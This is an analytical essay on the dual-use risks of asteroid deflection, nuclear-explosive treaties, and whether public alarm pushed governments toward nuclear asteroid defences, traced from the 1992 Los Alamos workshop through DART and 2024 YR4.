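Deudney became less worried about attacks between countries on Earth. In *The Dawn of the Age of DART* (2023), he considers the military appeal of large asteroids "probably quite low", because an attacker would be indirectly committing suicide. He expects the danger to grow if people settle Mars or the asteroids. Settlers there could attack Earth without harming their own climate, and if they routinely moved asteroids for mining, the skills and equipment would be common.

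He also points out that near-Earth objects together have perhaps ten million or a hundred million times the destructive potential of all nuclear weapons. This total is a poor guide to the threat, since nobody could use more than a tiny part of it. His argument about settlers is more serious, but it depends on large, independent and hostile colonies, none of which exist. Founders Pledge agrees that the risk might rise in such a future, but expects that a civilisation that advanced would have faster and more accurate weapons than asteroids.

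In 2022 Deudney wanted to ban any single government or company from changing an asteroid's orbit. Instead, a consortium of leading states would do the work, staffed by members of their armed forces who would monitor one another. He accepted that the consortium might break up and leave several states with the technology. A year later he was still asking the leading spacefaring states to conduct all deflection tests together. Joint testing seems a sensible precaution even if the risk is small, because it would make secret work harder to explain away and its drawbacks would be mostly diplomatic.

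In The Precipice (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered asteroids and comets the best handled of all the risks to humanity's survival. But he warned that methods for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, either in a war or through an accident in asteroid mining. He thought this extremely unlikely, but possibly still more likely than a catastrophic natural impact.

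That is consistent with the break-even calculation. Because surveys have made the natural risk so small, Founders Pledge can be right that asteroid weapons are a bad idea and Ord can be right that they might be the larger risk. They would disagree only if one of them estimated the probability of misuse, and there is no history on which to base an estimate.

### Nuclear devices and the treaties

Nuclear explosives appeal to engineers because they can deliver far more energy than a collision. A 2007 NASA report, which Byers and Boley quote, rated nuclear explosions close to an asteroid 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it compared. Scientific American presented the report as a counterargument to people who wanted a world free of nuclear weapons.

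One danger of nuclear defences is that they give governments a respectable reason to keep warheads or go on testing them. In *Planetary Defense*, James Green (2019), a professor of international law, recalls that in 1996 China argued that it needed underground tests to be ready for an asteroid. Other countries saw the argument as cover for weapons development. Green adds that a "peaceful" nuclear device is technically identical to a weapon. India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, but other countries widely regarded it as a weapons test.

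Several treaties bear on nuclear defence, though none was written with asteroids in mind:

| Treaty | What it bans | Consequence for asteroid defence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water | Probably rules out both tests and use; China, France and North Korea are not members |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or stationed in space | Probably rules out devices kept ready in space, but not one launched directly from Earth |
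| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Would rule out any use, but is not in force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Having or using any nuclear explosive | Rules out any use by its members, which include no nuclear power |

Lawyers have looked for gaps in these rules. One argued that an object becomes a weapon only when someone uses it as one, as David did with a stone against Goliath. Green answers that a gun is still a weapon when used as a doorstop, and that a nuclear device is more like the gun than the stone. This dispute affects only the Outer Space Treaty, because the 1963 treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" in space as well as weapons tests. Its drafters added those words to stop countries from claiming a peaceful purpose. Byers and Boley think the ban now binds even most countries that never joined the 1963 treaty, because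 states have respected it for so long. Both acknowledge that fear of damage might also explain the states' restraint.

A government facing a real impact would have a few legal ways round the ban. Self-defence does not really fit, since no one has attacked. The UN Security Council could probably authorise a nuclear mission, but any of its five permanent members could veto it. A state could also plead necessity, which can excuse breaking the law if doing so is the only way to avert a "grave and imminent peril".

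The International Court of Justice has accepted that a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain enough. That requirement could be a problem for asteroid missions, which may need to launch before an impact is certain. In a 2019 exercise, planners were already considering launches when the chance of impact was only 10%, and kinetic impactors would have worked best if they left early. A government might lose its best opportunity if it waited until it could prove necessity, but it might break the law if it launched earlier against an asteroid that would have missed Earth.

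Green proposes a narrow exception to the treaties that would allow a nuclear launch from Earth against a large asteroid once astronomers had confirmed it was going to hit. Qualified majorities of independent experts and of member states would have to approve the launch. Nuclear tests and devices stationed in space would remain illegal, even though Green accepts that this might reduce a mission's chance of success. The proposal applies Sagan and Ostro's advice to the law, since states would agree on the rules now and use the device only when they needed it. It would also deny governments the excuse that China used in 1996.

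### Comparing impacts with nuclear war

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), has made the most direct attempt to compare the two dangers. He was once fairly supportive of nuclear defence. In *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?* (2015), he wrote that a stockpile used only against asteroids and comets "merits serious consideration" and did not seem, at first glance, to interfere with disarmament.

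Baum was more doubtful in his later work. In *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019), he pointed out that other methods could deal with many asteroids, so nuclear devices might be needed only for the largest and most imminent impacts, which reduces their benefit. Their effect on the risk of war is harder to judge, because scholars disagree about whether nuclear weapons make the world more dangerous. They make a major war far more destructive, but they may also make one less likely by deterring attack.

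In GCRI's summary of his article, Baum judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the overall risk, but says he has low confidence in this judgement.

Even a tiny increase in the chance of nuclear war could cancel out the benefit of a nuclear defence against asteroids. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, and that a war would be about as bad as the impact of a very large asteroid. After the surveys, the yearly chance of such an impact is about 1 in 5 million. If a nuclear defence prevented every one of those impacts but raised the chance of war by one part in 5,000, the two effects would cancel out. Its total benefit would double if it instead lowered the chance of war by the same fraction. Nobody can measure a change that small, or say with confidence whether it would be an increase or a decrease.

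In a later paper, published in 2021, Baum examined specific ways asteroid defence could affect war. GCRI summarises the paper in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. He found that keeping nuclear devices for use against asteroids would significantly hinder disarmament only in future decades, if countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than today. A few such devices make little difference while arsenals are large, but they could be a serious obstacle to removing the last warheads. Using a nuclear device in space might also weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons in war.

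These results favour leaving the decision open. Nuclear powers will have warheads for years to come anyway, so a separate stockpile would add little to their ability to respond. But a nuclear mission would need its own rocket and spacecraft because, as Byers and Boley note, ballistic missiles cannot escape Earth's gravity. Governments could study designs for both without building or testing new explosives.

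Asteroids could also start a war even if nobody had built defences against them. If one exploded over a country during a crisis, its leaders might mistake the explosion for a nuclear attack and strike back at an enemy that had done nothing. Baum found 15 past false alarms in which people suspected a nuclear attack, none of which involved a real explosion. He also listed seven asteroid impacts or similar events that might have caused such a mistake, including an explosion over the Pacific in 1990 and one of 173 kilotons over the Bering Sea in 2018. The US military assessed both of these as possible nuclear events.

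None of these led to a war, and the danger would depend on where and when an asteroid exploded. But reducing that danger would cost little, because astronomers can warn armed forces about approaching objects and officers can learn what an asteroid explosion looks like. Better surveys would therefore reduce the risk of nuclear war a little, whereas a nuclear stockpile might increase it.

### When a deflection only partly works

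A deflection mission can do harm even if everyone involved means well. Pushing an asteroid away from Earth moves its expected impact point across the surface until that point passes the edge of the planet. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits, but somewhere else. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for Africa, for example, a mission that fell short might have moved the impact along its risk corridor to South Asia or South America.

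The 2019 exercise showed another way for a mission to go wrong. Its imaginary asteroid was between 140 and 220 metres wide and on course for Denver, Colorado. Five space agencies built and launched six kinetic impactors, three of which reached the asteroid. The collisions pushed most of it clear of Earth, but one broke off a piece 60 metres wide, which headed towards New York. The agencies had not sent a nuclear device even as a backup, because governments could not agree on it in time.

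A 60-metre piece would have about a twenty-seventh of the mass of a 180-metre asteroid, so measured by mass, the mission removed most of the danger. But it also put a much larger city in the path of the remaining piece. A mission's success therefore can't be judged only by the total energy the asteroid delivers. The organisers wrote the scenario to raise difficult questions, so it doesn't show how often a deflection would fail like this.

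Engineers can reduce this risk by using several small pushes, which are less likely to break an asteroid than one large push. A gentler method is the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies beside the asteroid for years and pulls it slightly with its own gravity, without touching it. Operators could watch the orbit change during the mission. But the spacecraft would have to be heavy and carry a lot of fuel, and the method needs a long warning, so it would be no use against an asteroid discovered a year before impact.

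The break-even calculation includes the number of deaths but not who would die. Even if a mission cut expected deaths by 90%, people in a previously safe country that it put at risk might not consider it a success. Byers and Boley consider what would happen if such a country tried to stop the launch by force and called it self-defence. They think this is unlikely, because preparing a mission takes time and governments could consult one another first. The Outer Space Treaty already requires states to take account of each other's interests, and to consult before an activity that could interfere harmfully with others' work in space.

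A clumsy deflection could also be expensive for the state that attempted it. Under a 1972 convention, a state is liable for damage that its space objects cause on Earth, even if it was not at fault. Byers and Boley note that a plea of necessity could excuse a breach of law but would not remove the duty to pay compensation. The Security Council could waive liability in advance, but a permanent member could veto that too.

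This might discourage a country from helping others. If an asteroid threatened a state with no space programme, a country with a suitable spacecraft would owe nothing for the damage if it did nothing, but if it tried to help, it could become responsible for a city it had not meant to endanger. A legal working group set up by the space agencies' planning forum concluded that states were free to decide whether to assist. Byers and Boley disagree, and argue that the duty to rescue people in distress at sea reflects a general principle that would also apply to an asteroid threat. Even in their view, a state could weigh the risks and costs of acting, and would not have to build a defence it did not already have.

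## Has public alarm pushed governments towards risky asteroid defences?

Nuclear interceptors and new bombs for destroying asteroids have had determined supporters since at least 1992. Public attention has surged several times since then, each time giving governments a reason to pay for these weapons. If alarm pushes governments towards dangerous defences, we would expect some of the money that followed these scares to have gone to such weapons.

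### The weapons scientists

In March 1989 an asteroid about 300 metres wide passed Earth at less than twice the Moon's distance, and astronomers discovered it only after it had gone by. Newspapers covered the near miss, a society of aerospace engineers called for action, and Congress asked NASA for two studies, one on finding dangerous asteroids and one on stopping them. Publicity therefore helped start official work on asteroid defence, although at first the government paid only for meetings.

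The study on stopping asteroids centred on a three-day workshop in January 1992, which NASA sponsored and Los Alamos National Laboratory hosted, according to the laboratory's *Proceedings of the Near-Earth-Object Interception workshop*. John Rather of NASA, who convened it, invited many former colleagues from the American nuclear weapons laboratories and, at the last minute, a few astronomers, including David Morrison, who had chaired the other study. Edward Teller, the physicist often called the father of the hydrogen bomb, dominated the workshop, which Morrison (2003) described after Teller's death.

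A paper by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood claimed that rocks at least four metres across hit the ground about once a year and kill hundreds of people a year on average. The astronomers were baffled, since nobody had noticed these deaths. Morrison and the geologist Gene Shoemaker explained that rocks this small do not get through the atmosphere. Nobody in the audience asked a question, and the weapons scientists went on to present ways of shooting down four-metre rocks at the last moment with interceptors kept on launch pads. Some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that the rocks were about the size of a nuclear missile.

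For larger asteroids, Teller suggested developing a bomb far more powerful than any in existence. Morrison remembers him suggesting one a million times more powerful, while Discover's *How to Stop a Killer Asteroid* gives 10,000 times. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons, so even the lower figure means about 500,000 megatons, five times the energy Sagan and Ostro gave for the impact of an asteroid 1.5 kilometres wide.

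Time's *Look Out* called the workshop "tumultuous" but reported general agreement on sending a rocket with a warhead to push a threatening object off course. Morrison says instead that the weapons scientists were polite in public and never questioned each other's talks, and that the astronomers heard other opinions only in private. His account is probably more accurate, because the organisers had barred the press.

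According to Chapman, Robert Park, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was among the critics who doubted the weapons scientists' motives. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied one of the laboratories, agreed with Park. In the Center for Public Integrity's *A new use for nuclear weapons* (2013), Gusterson said the laboratories were responding to the loss of their mission after the Soviet Union collapsed, rather than to any danger from asteroids. He said American interest in asteroids faded once the laboratories had found work maintaining old warheads without testing them. The timing supports him, because the danger from asteroids had not changed in those years.

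A self-interested proposal can still be technically sound. In *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, Ahrens and Harris (1992) calculated that a spacecraft could divert an object about 100 metres wide by hitting it, but that nuclear explosions seemed the only practical way to divert larger ones. Thomas Ahrens was a university geophysicist and Alan Harris was an asteroid specialist at JPL, so neither needed to find new work for a weapons laboratory.

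### Why nobody tested a bomb on an asteroid

In April 1993 Pete Worden, a US Air Force colonel, brought astronomers and American and Russian weapons experts together at Erice in Sicily. He also invited reporters and critics of the American missile defence programme. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to test nuclear explosions on real asteroids. He argued that engineers needed the practice and governments needed time to get used to agreeing on such explosions.

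Worden, Shoemaker and all the survey astronomers at the meeting opposed Teller. After a heated argument, they settled on a statement that "many of us" believed construction and testing could wait until a specific threat appeared. Morrison explains that "many" meant nearly everyone except Teller.

Teller found a friendlier audience the next year in Snezhinsk, a closed Russian city where about 15,000 nuclear workers and their families lived. Many of the scientists there were looking for new work. Wood assured them that no treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in space for defence against asteroids, although the 1963 test ban treaty did.

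At a 1995 meeting in California, Teller discussed how to win over politicians, who he thought paid close attention only to what happened during their own terms. He recommended presenting the case truthfully but "emphasizing the things that ought to be emphasized". He asked for about $10 million for telescopes and for one to three experiments a year on passing asteroids, starting with tungsten blades to slice them up and moving on to nuclear explosives. Teller was trying to create concern about asteroids, which suggests that public concern had not prompted his proposals. Most people had also never heard of the danger when the Los Alamos workshop took place, nine months before the Swift-Tuttle scare.

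No government has tested a nuclear weapon on an asteroid. The US military planned a non-nuclear experiment, Clementine 2, which would have fired small probes into asteroids, but President Clinton vetoed its funding in October 1997 and it never flew.

### Mellor's argument about stories

Many astronomers disliked the idea of weapons in space, yet they kept meeting the people who designed them. To explain this, Mellor (2007) argued in *Colliding Worlds* that astronomers had come to describe asteroids through a familiar story, in which a terrible threat approaches from space and technology saves the world. In her view, because this story is incomplete without a weapon, telling it moved astronomers towards a military solution and helped to make war in space seem legitimate.

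This argument does not require an alarmed public, because experts can tell such stories to officials and to one another. Some of Morrison's recollections fit the argument. He attended the meetings in Los Alamos, Sicily and Russia, and co-wrote a chapter with Teller for the main scientific book on impacts.

His recollections also contain the best answer to Mellor, although he published them four years before her article. The astronomers warned of the threat but rejected the military response at Erice. The chapter with Teller attributes the call for early experiments to him alone. Morrison points out in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* that Carl Sagan and Teller agreed that impacts were a real danger and that astronomers should search for threatening objects. But they favoured opposite policies on defence, because Sagan worried about the deflection dilemma and wanted to put off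 building any.

Mellor could reply that astronomers lent the weapons scientists credibility simply by appearing with them. That is plausible, but governments spent very little on weapons for use against asteroids, which suggests that any added credibility had little effect on policy.

### The survey goal of 1998

On 21 May 1998, ten weeks after the 1997 XF11 scare, NASA promised a House subcommittee that it would find 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre by 2009. *Deep Impact*, a film about a comet, had just opened, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, was due that summer. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* linked the hearing to the films and to growing public awareness.

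Chapman thought the scare had changed NASA's attitude. Earlier in the decade the agency had done as little as possible about asteroids, perhaps because it feared ridicule. After the scare, asteroid impacts became the second most common subject of public messages to NASA's head, Dan Goldin, behind the "Face on Mars", a hill that some people took for an alien monument.

But the goal was older than the scare. Morrison's committee had proposed a similar survey in 1992. Johnson (1995), in *Preparing for Planetary Defense*, reported that after fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994, a House committee asked NASA and the Defense Department to plan a ten-year search for objects wider than a kilometre. The collision made news around the world, but it was also evidence of the damage impacts can do, because astronomers watched the fragments leave dark marks as large as Earth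 in Jupiter's atmosphere. The XF11 scare and the films probably hastened a decision that experts and some members of Congress had wanted for years.

The scare did not bring in much money either. NASA had been spending about $1.5 million a year on its searches and claimed to have doubled that. Several congressmen complained that it was spending less than it had promised, and Chapman reported that only about $700,000 of new money was available for 2000. He did not try to frighten Congress into paying more. In testimony published by his employer, the Southwest Research Institute, he said the threat deserved thought but "we can still sleep well at night".

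All this money went to finding asteroids. In *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, Bolden later estimated that NASA had catalogued 95% of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre. If public alarm brought that survey forward by even a year or two, it did some good at very little cost.

### NASA's 2007 report and its critics

Close passes by newly discovered asteroids kept the subject in the news after 1998. A briefing paper from the U.S. House of Representatives gave this as one reason for growing attention to the threat. At a hearing, Representative Anthony Weiner argued that a country that could spend $100 million on a summer film could afford to protect itself from real asteroids, according to SpaceNews.

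In December 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide within 15 years, and to report on how to divert one. The Apophis scare a year earlier may have helped the law to pass, but a NASA study team had recommended the 140-metre limit in 2003, before anyone discovered Apophis.

NASA's reply, *Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Analysis of Alternatives* (2007), rated nuclear explosions near an asteroid as the most effective way to deflect it, though it called kinetic impactors the most mature method. Russell Schweickart, a former astronaut who chaired the B612 Foundation, which campaigns for asteroid defence, thought the analysis was badly flawed. In *Testimony of Russell Schweickart, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects* (2007), he argued that NASA had favoured nuclear explosives because it had tested its methods on unusually large objects. Even the smallest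 of these belonged to a group that accounts for only 2% of likely impacts and strikes once in 35,000 years.

Schweickart's figures imply that an object at least the size of the Tunguska asteroid arrives about every 700 years. If Farnocchia's estimate of 5,000 years is closer to the truth, objects as large as those NASA considered make up about 14% of impacts, so Schweickart probably overstated his case. Most threats would still be smaller than that.

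Schweickart also complained that NASA had judged effectiveness only by the strength of the push. The push must also be accurate enough to keep the asteroid out of the keyholes that lead to a later impact. The push from an explosion or a collision is unpredictable, and experts thought estimates of its force might be wrong by a factor of two to five or more. Schweickart wanted a second spacecraft to check the new orbit and, if necessary, correct it with a small, steady pull.

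Chapman marked up a copy of the report at a NASA official's invitation, and he thought one of its conclusions was backwards. NASA had supposed that a nuclear explosion required little knowledge of the asteroid and a gravity tractor required a lot. In fact the explosion required more, because it could break up a fragile asteroid.

Public alarm is an unlikely reason for NASA's preference for nuclear weapons, because there was no major impact scare when it wrote the report. Scientific American's *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* reports that the agency coordinated its reply with the White House, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. That gave the laboratories a chance to influence the result, but it does not prove that they did. The finding may also have suited NASA's budget, since the warheads already existed and the agency did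 not want to pay for anything new. It told Congress that it could not start a new programme even to find asteroids.

Elected politicians wanted more telescopes. At the November 2007 hearing, they warned that NASA's thrift could expose humanity to a catastrophe (AFP, *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact*, 2007). A NASA official replied that the agency had other goals and too little money. The report did not lead to a nuclear programme.

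Some journalists did try to raise the alarm. In 2008 Gregg Easterbrook wrote in The Atlantic that scientists increasingly saw asteroids as a serious danger. Morrison (2008) replied that current estimates of the risk were a third to a half of those he and Chapman had published in 1994. Easterbrook's article could have helped astronomers like Morrison attract funding, so the correction suggests that funding was not his only concern.

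### After Chelyabinsk

The Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013 did real damage, so it deserved more public attention than any false alarm. Green describes an unprecedented rise in political will after the explosion, and greater government interest in nuclear deflection.

Much of the nuclear interest came from Russia. Within weeks of Chelyabinsk, Russian media reported that the country's Academy of Sciences had proposed spending $2 billion on asteroid defence, with a megaton warhead for emergencies. Oleg Shubin, a senior official at the state nuclear agency, told parliamentarians that stopping a kilometre-wide asteroid would take a device much larger than one megaton. Shubin had held the idea since 1995, when he attended Teller's conference and co-wrote papers there on the nuclear option, but Chelyabinsk gave him a larger audience.

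In September 2013 the United States and Russia signed an agreement on nuclear research. A US press release listed "defense from asteroids" as a possible subject, but the 47-page agreement did not mention asteroids. A former official told the Center for Public Integrity that Donald Cook, who oversaw the American weapons laboratories, was an important supporter of the idea. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear proliferation, objected that the plan risked weakening treaties against a real danger to guard against a hypothetical one. Cooperation largely stopped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016.

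The US government took one small step that carried some risk. In April 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officials were keeping nuclear components from an old type of warhead they had listed as surplus in 2012, while senior officials considered whether to use them against asteroids. Keeping the components delayed some disarmament, which is what critics of nuclear defence fear. But the public had not demanded it, and most people never heard about it.

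Spending on nuclear defence remained small. NASA awarded at least $878,000 in the two years before October 2013 for research on stopping asteroids, some of it on non-nuclear methods. David Dearborn, a weapons designer and the leading American supporter of the nuclear option, had worked on it in his own time until 2012. He estimated that about a dozen scientists at the laboratories had worked on the problem, none of them full-time.

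NASA's total budget for near-Earth objects grew much faster, from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, according to its inspector general. But it had already reached about $20 million in 2012, the year before the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded over Russia, so the explosion can't account for that earlier growth. Most of the money paid for finding and tracking asteroids.

President Obama's 2010 plan to send astronauts to an asteroid better explains the earlier rise. A small group of NASA staff had campaigned for such a trip since 2006. The anthropologist Valerie Olson spent time with them, and *American Extreme* (Olson, 2010) describes how they presented asteroids both as threats and as places to visit and find raw materials. In April 2013, two months after Chelyabinsk, the White House asked for $105 million to begin a project to capture a small asteroid for astronauts to study. NASA said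 the $2.5 billion project would also help people learn how to handle dangerous asteroids. Engineers had worked out the idea in 2012, so Chelyabinsk added an argument for an existing project. The House science committee called the request "premature", and NASA cancelled the project in 2017.

The United Nations moved quickly too, but it had prepared in advance. At a meeting in Vienna during the week of the explosion, a UN working group was presenting its plan for an asteroid warning network and a mission planning group. The General Assembly welcomed the plan that December.

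### DART

NASA's first full test of asteroid deflection cost about $330 million and ended on 26 September 2022, when the DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos. Common Dreams (2022) quoted critics who thought the money should have gone to fighting climate change, which one of them called a problem "thousands of times greater". But DART cost less than a thousandth of the roughly $370 billion Congress had just voted for climate and clean energy, which weakens their complaint.

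DART's origins have little to do with a public scare. Schweickart had asked Congress for a deflection test in 2007, and the European Space Agency had already studied one. An American expert panel supported the idea in 2010, and scientists began planning DART in 2011. The Chelyabinsk meteor probably made the mission easier to fund, but NASA did not approve the preliminary design until 2017, after most of the public had lost interest.

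Several supporters of kinetic impactors also opposed nuclear weapons. The geophysicist Jay Melosh, for example, was shocked in 1995 to find American and Russian bomb designers planning "the biggest bombs ever" together. He spent the following years arguing that spacecraft could deflect asteroids by colliding with them, and helped run a NASA mission that hit a comet with a 370-kilogram projectile in 2005. The United States has spent most of its deflection money on kinetic impactors, the method with the least potential for misuse, partly because of people who were alarmed by nuclear weapons.

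NASA has committed far more money to finding asteroids than to deflecting them. The NEO Surveyor telescope has a budget of about $1.2 billion, nearly four times the cost of the DART deflection test. But in early 2022, with DART already on its way, NASA proposed delaying the telescope by two years to pay for other missions.

### What governments did about 2024 YR4

In February 2025, while the chance of an impact was rising, newspapers reported that China was recruiting a planetary defence team. A Chinese agency responsible for defence science and industry had advertised 16 jobs for young graduates, three of them in planetary defence. The work included research on asteroid monitoring and early warning.

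Headlines linked the advertisements to 2024 YR4, but Chinese officials had announced plans for a warning system and a deflection test in 2022. Their engineers had since chosen a target about 30 metres wide and hoped to launch a kinetic impactor in 2027. The scare may have influenced when the agency advertised, or it may only have made an ordinary job notice newsworthy. Even if the scare did prompt the advertisements, recruiting for three junior posts would be a very mild response to a 2% chance of losing a city.

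The space agencies waited for better data before planning a mission, as agreed. In May a House subcommittee held a hearing on NASA's defence strategy. Payload's *Congress Examines NASA's Planetary Protection Duty* names three witnesses, none of them from a weapons laboratory: NASA's head of science, the leader of the NEO Surveyor project and the director of the Minor Planet Center. According to a Space Foundation summary, NEO Surveyor should allow astronomers, within 10 to 12 years, to reach the goal of finding 90% of dangerous asteroids.

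The same month, the White House proposed large cuts to NASA's science programmes, including ending the OSIRIS-APEX mission, whose spacecraft was already on its way to study Apophis. The most serious asteroid warning on record had peaked only three months earlier.

European governments were more generous, agreeing in November 2025 to pay for Ramses, a separate mission to Apophis. ESA had begun preparing it before astronomers discovered 2024 YR4. Ramses will observe Apophis as it passes Earth in 2029 but cannot deflect it.

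The most drastic proposal came after the public had stopped worrying. In September 2025, Brent Barbee and colleagues published a study of missions that could prevent 2024 YR4 from hitting the Moon, when the chance of an impact was about 4%. They judged that deflecting the asteroid was impractical because its mass was too uncertain. Its diameter was known only to within about seven metres either way, so even with a known density, the largest possible mass would be about twice the smallest. Planners therefore could not predict how far a given push would move it.

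Breaking the asteroid into small, widely scattered pieces looked more feasible. The team found launch dates between April 2030 and April 2032 for spacecraft that would break it up by collision, and between late 2029 and late 2031 for nuclear devices. They also recommended sending a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid first, ideally in 2028.

Many headlines focused on the nuclear option, although it was one of several the team had compared. Using it to protect satellites and perhaps some astronauts would probably have broken the 1963 test ban. No government had adopted any of these missions by February 2026, when the Webb observations made them unnecessary.

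The scare also gave new support to older campaigns. In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) cite 2024 YR4 as evidence that countries need international agreements ready for use. Since at least 2013, Lubin had been promoting his own defence, a huge array of lasers to vaporise asteroids. Agreements are a sensible precaution regardless of his other interests, and they cost much less than lasers.

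### Alarm, interests or evidence?

If public alarm were the main cause, governments should have started looking for a defence after a scare. In the main cases, experts had already proposed what governments later chose:

| Measure | Experts had proposed it by | Public attention | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of asteroids wider than 1 km | 1992 | 1997 XF11 and two films, 1998 | NASA adopted the goal in 1998 |
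| Survey of objects wider than 140 m | 2003 | Apophis, 2004 | Congress set the goal in 2005 |
| Test of a kinetic impactor | 2007 | Chelyabinsk, 2013 | NASA carried out DART in 2022 |
| Nuclear tests on asteroids | 1992 | All of these and 2024 YR4 | None |

Public attention probably affected when Congress held hearings and how easily projects got funding. It does not explain why governments chose telescopes and a small impactor over nuclear weapons, which were an option throughout. Public opinion may even have discouraged the nuclear option, since people in the 2023 survey disliked it. Keith Holsapple, an engineer who studied the nuclear option for NASA, recalled that it had been "politically incorrect" and that people hesitated to recommend it.

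The interests of experts and institutions better explain where the ideas came from. Weapons laboratories proposed weapons, NASA staff who wanted human exploration proposed sending astronauts, and astronomers proposed telescopes. Chapman noted that some observers defended the mistaken XF11 announcement because the publicity might bring them money. Aerospace companies also had an interest, and one lobbied in 2008 on the part of NASA's budget that covered asteroid detection. But self-interest alone can't explain who succeeded, because the weapons laboratories had more money and political influence than the astronomers and still got much less of what they wanted.

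Better evidence explains much of that difference. Surveys were cheap, and each asteroid they ruled out weakened the case for a large bomb. Evidence also explains some spending that looks like a response to fear. After Chelyabinsk, Peter Brown and colleagues found that objects tens of metres wide might hit Earth up to ten times as often as astronomers had thought. A government that increased its budget in 2014 could have been reacting to that finding, to the frightening videos or to both, and the budget figures don't show which.

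Public and political pressure has also influenced policy, alongside evidence. NASA had good reasons in 1992 to search for large asteroids, but it did little until after a scare and two films. Congress often wanted to move faster than NASA did. In these cases, pressure from the public and Congress corrected official neglect.

Alarm has mostly helped plans that were already well developed, so its effects depend on which plans are ready at the time. When the 1998 scare came, astronomers had a detailed survey proposal, and the military's one asteroid experiment had just lost its funding. If Teller had won the argument at Erice and governments had spent the next five years preparing nuclear tests, the scare could have helped those tests get funding.
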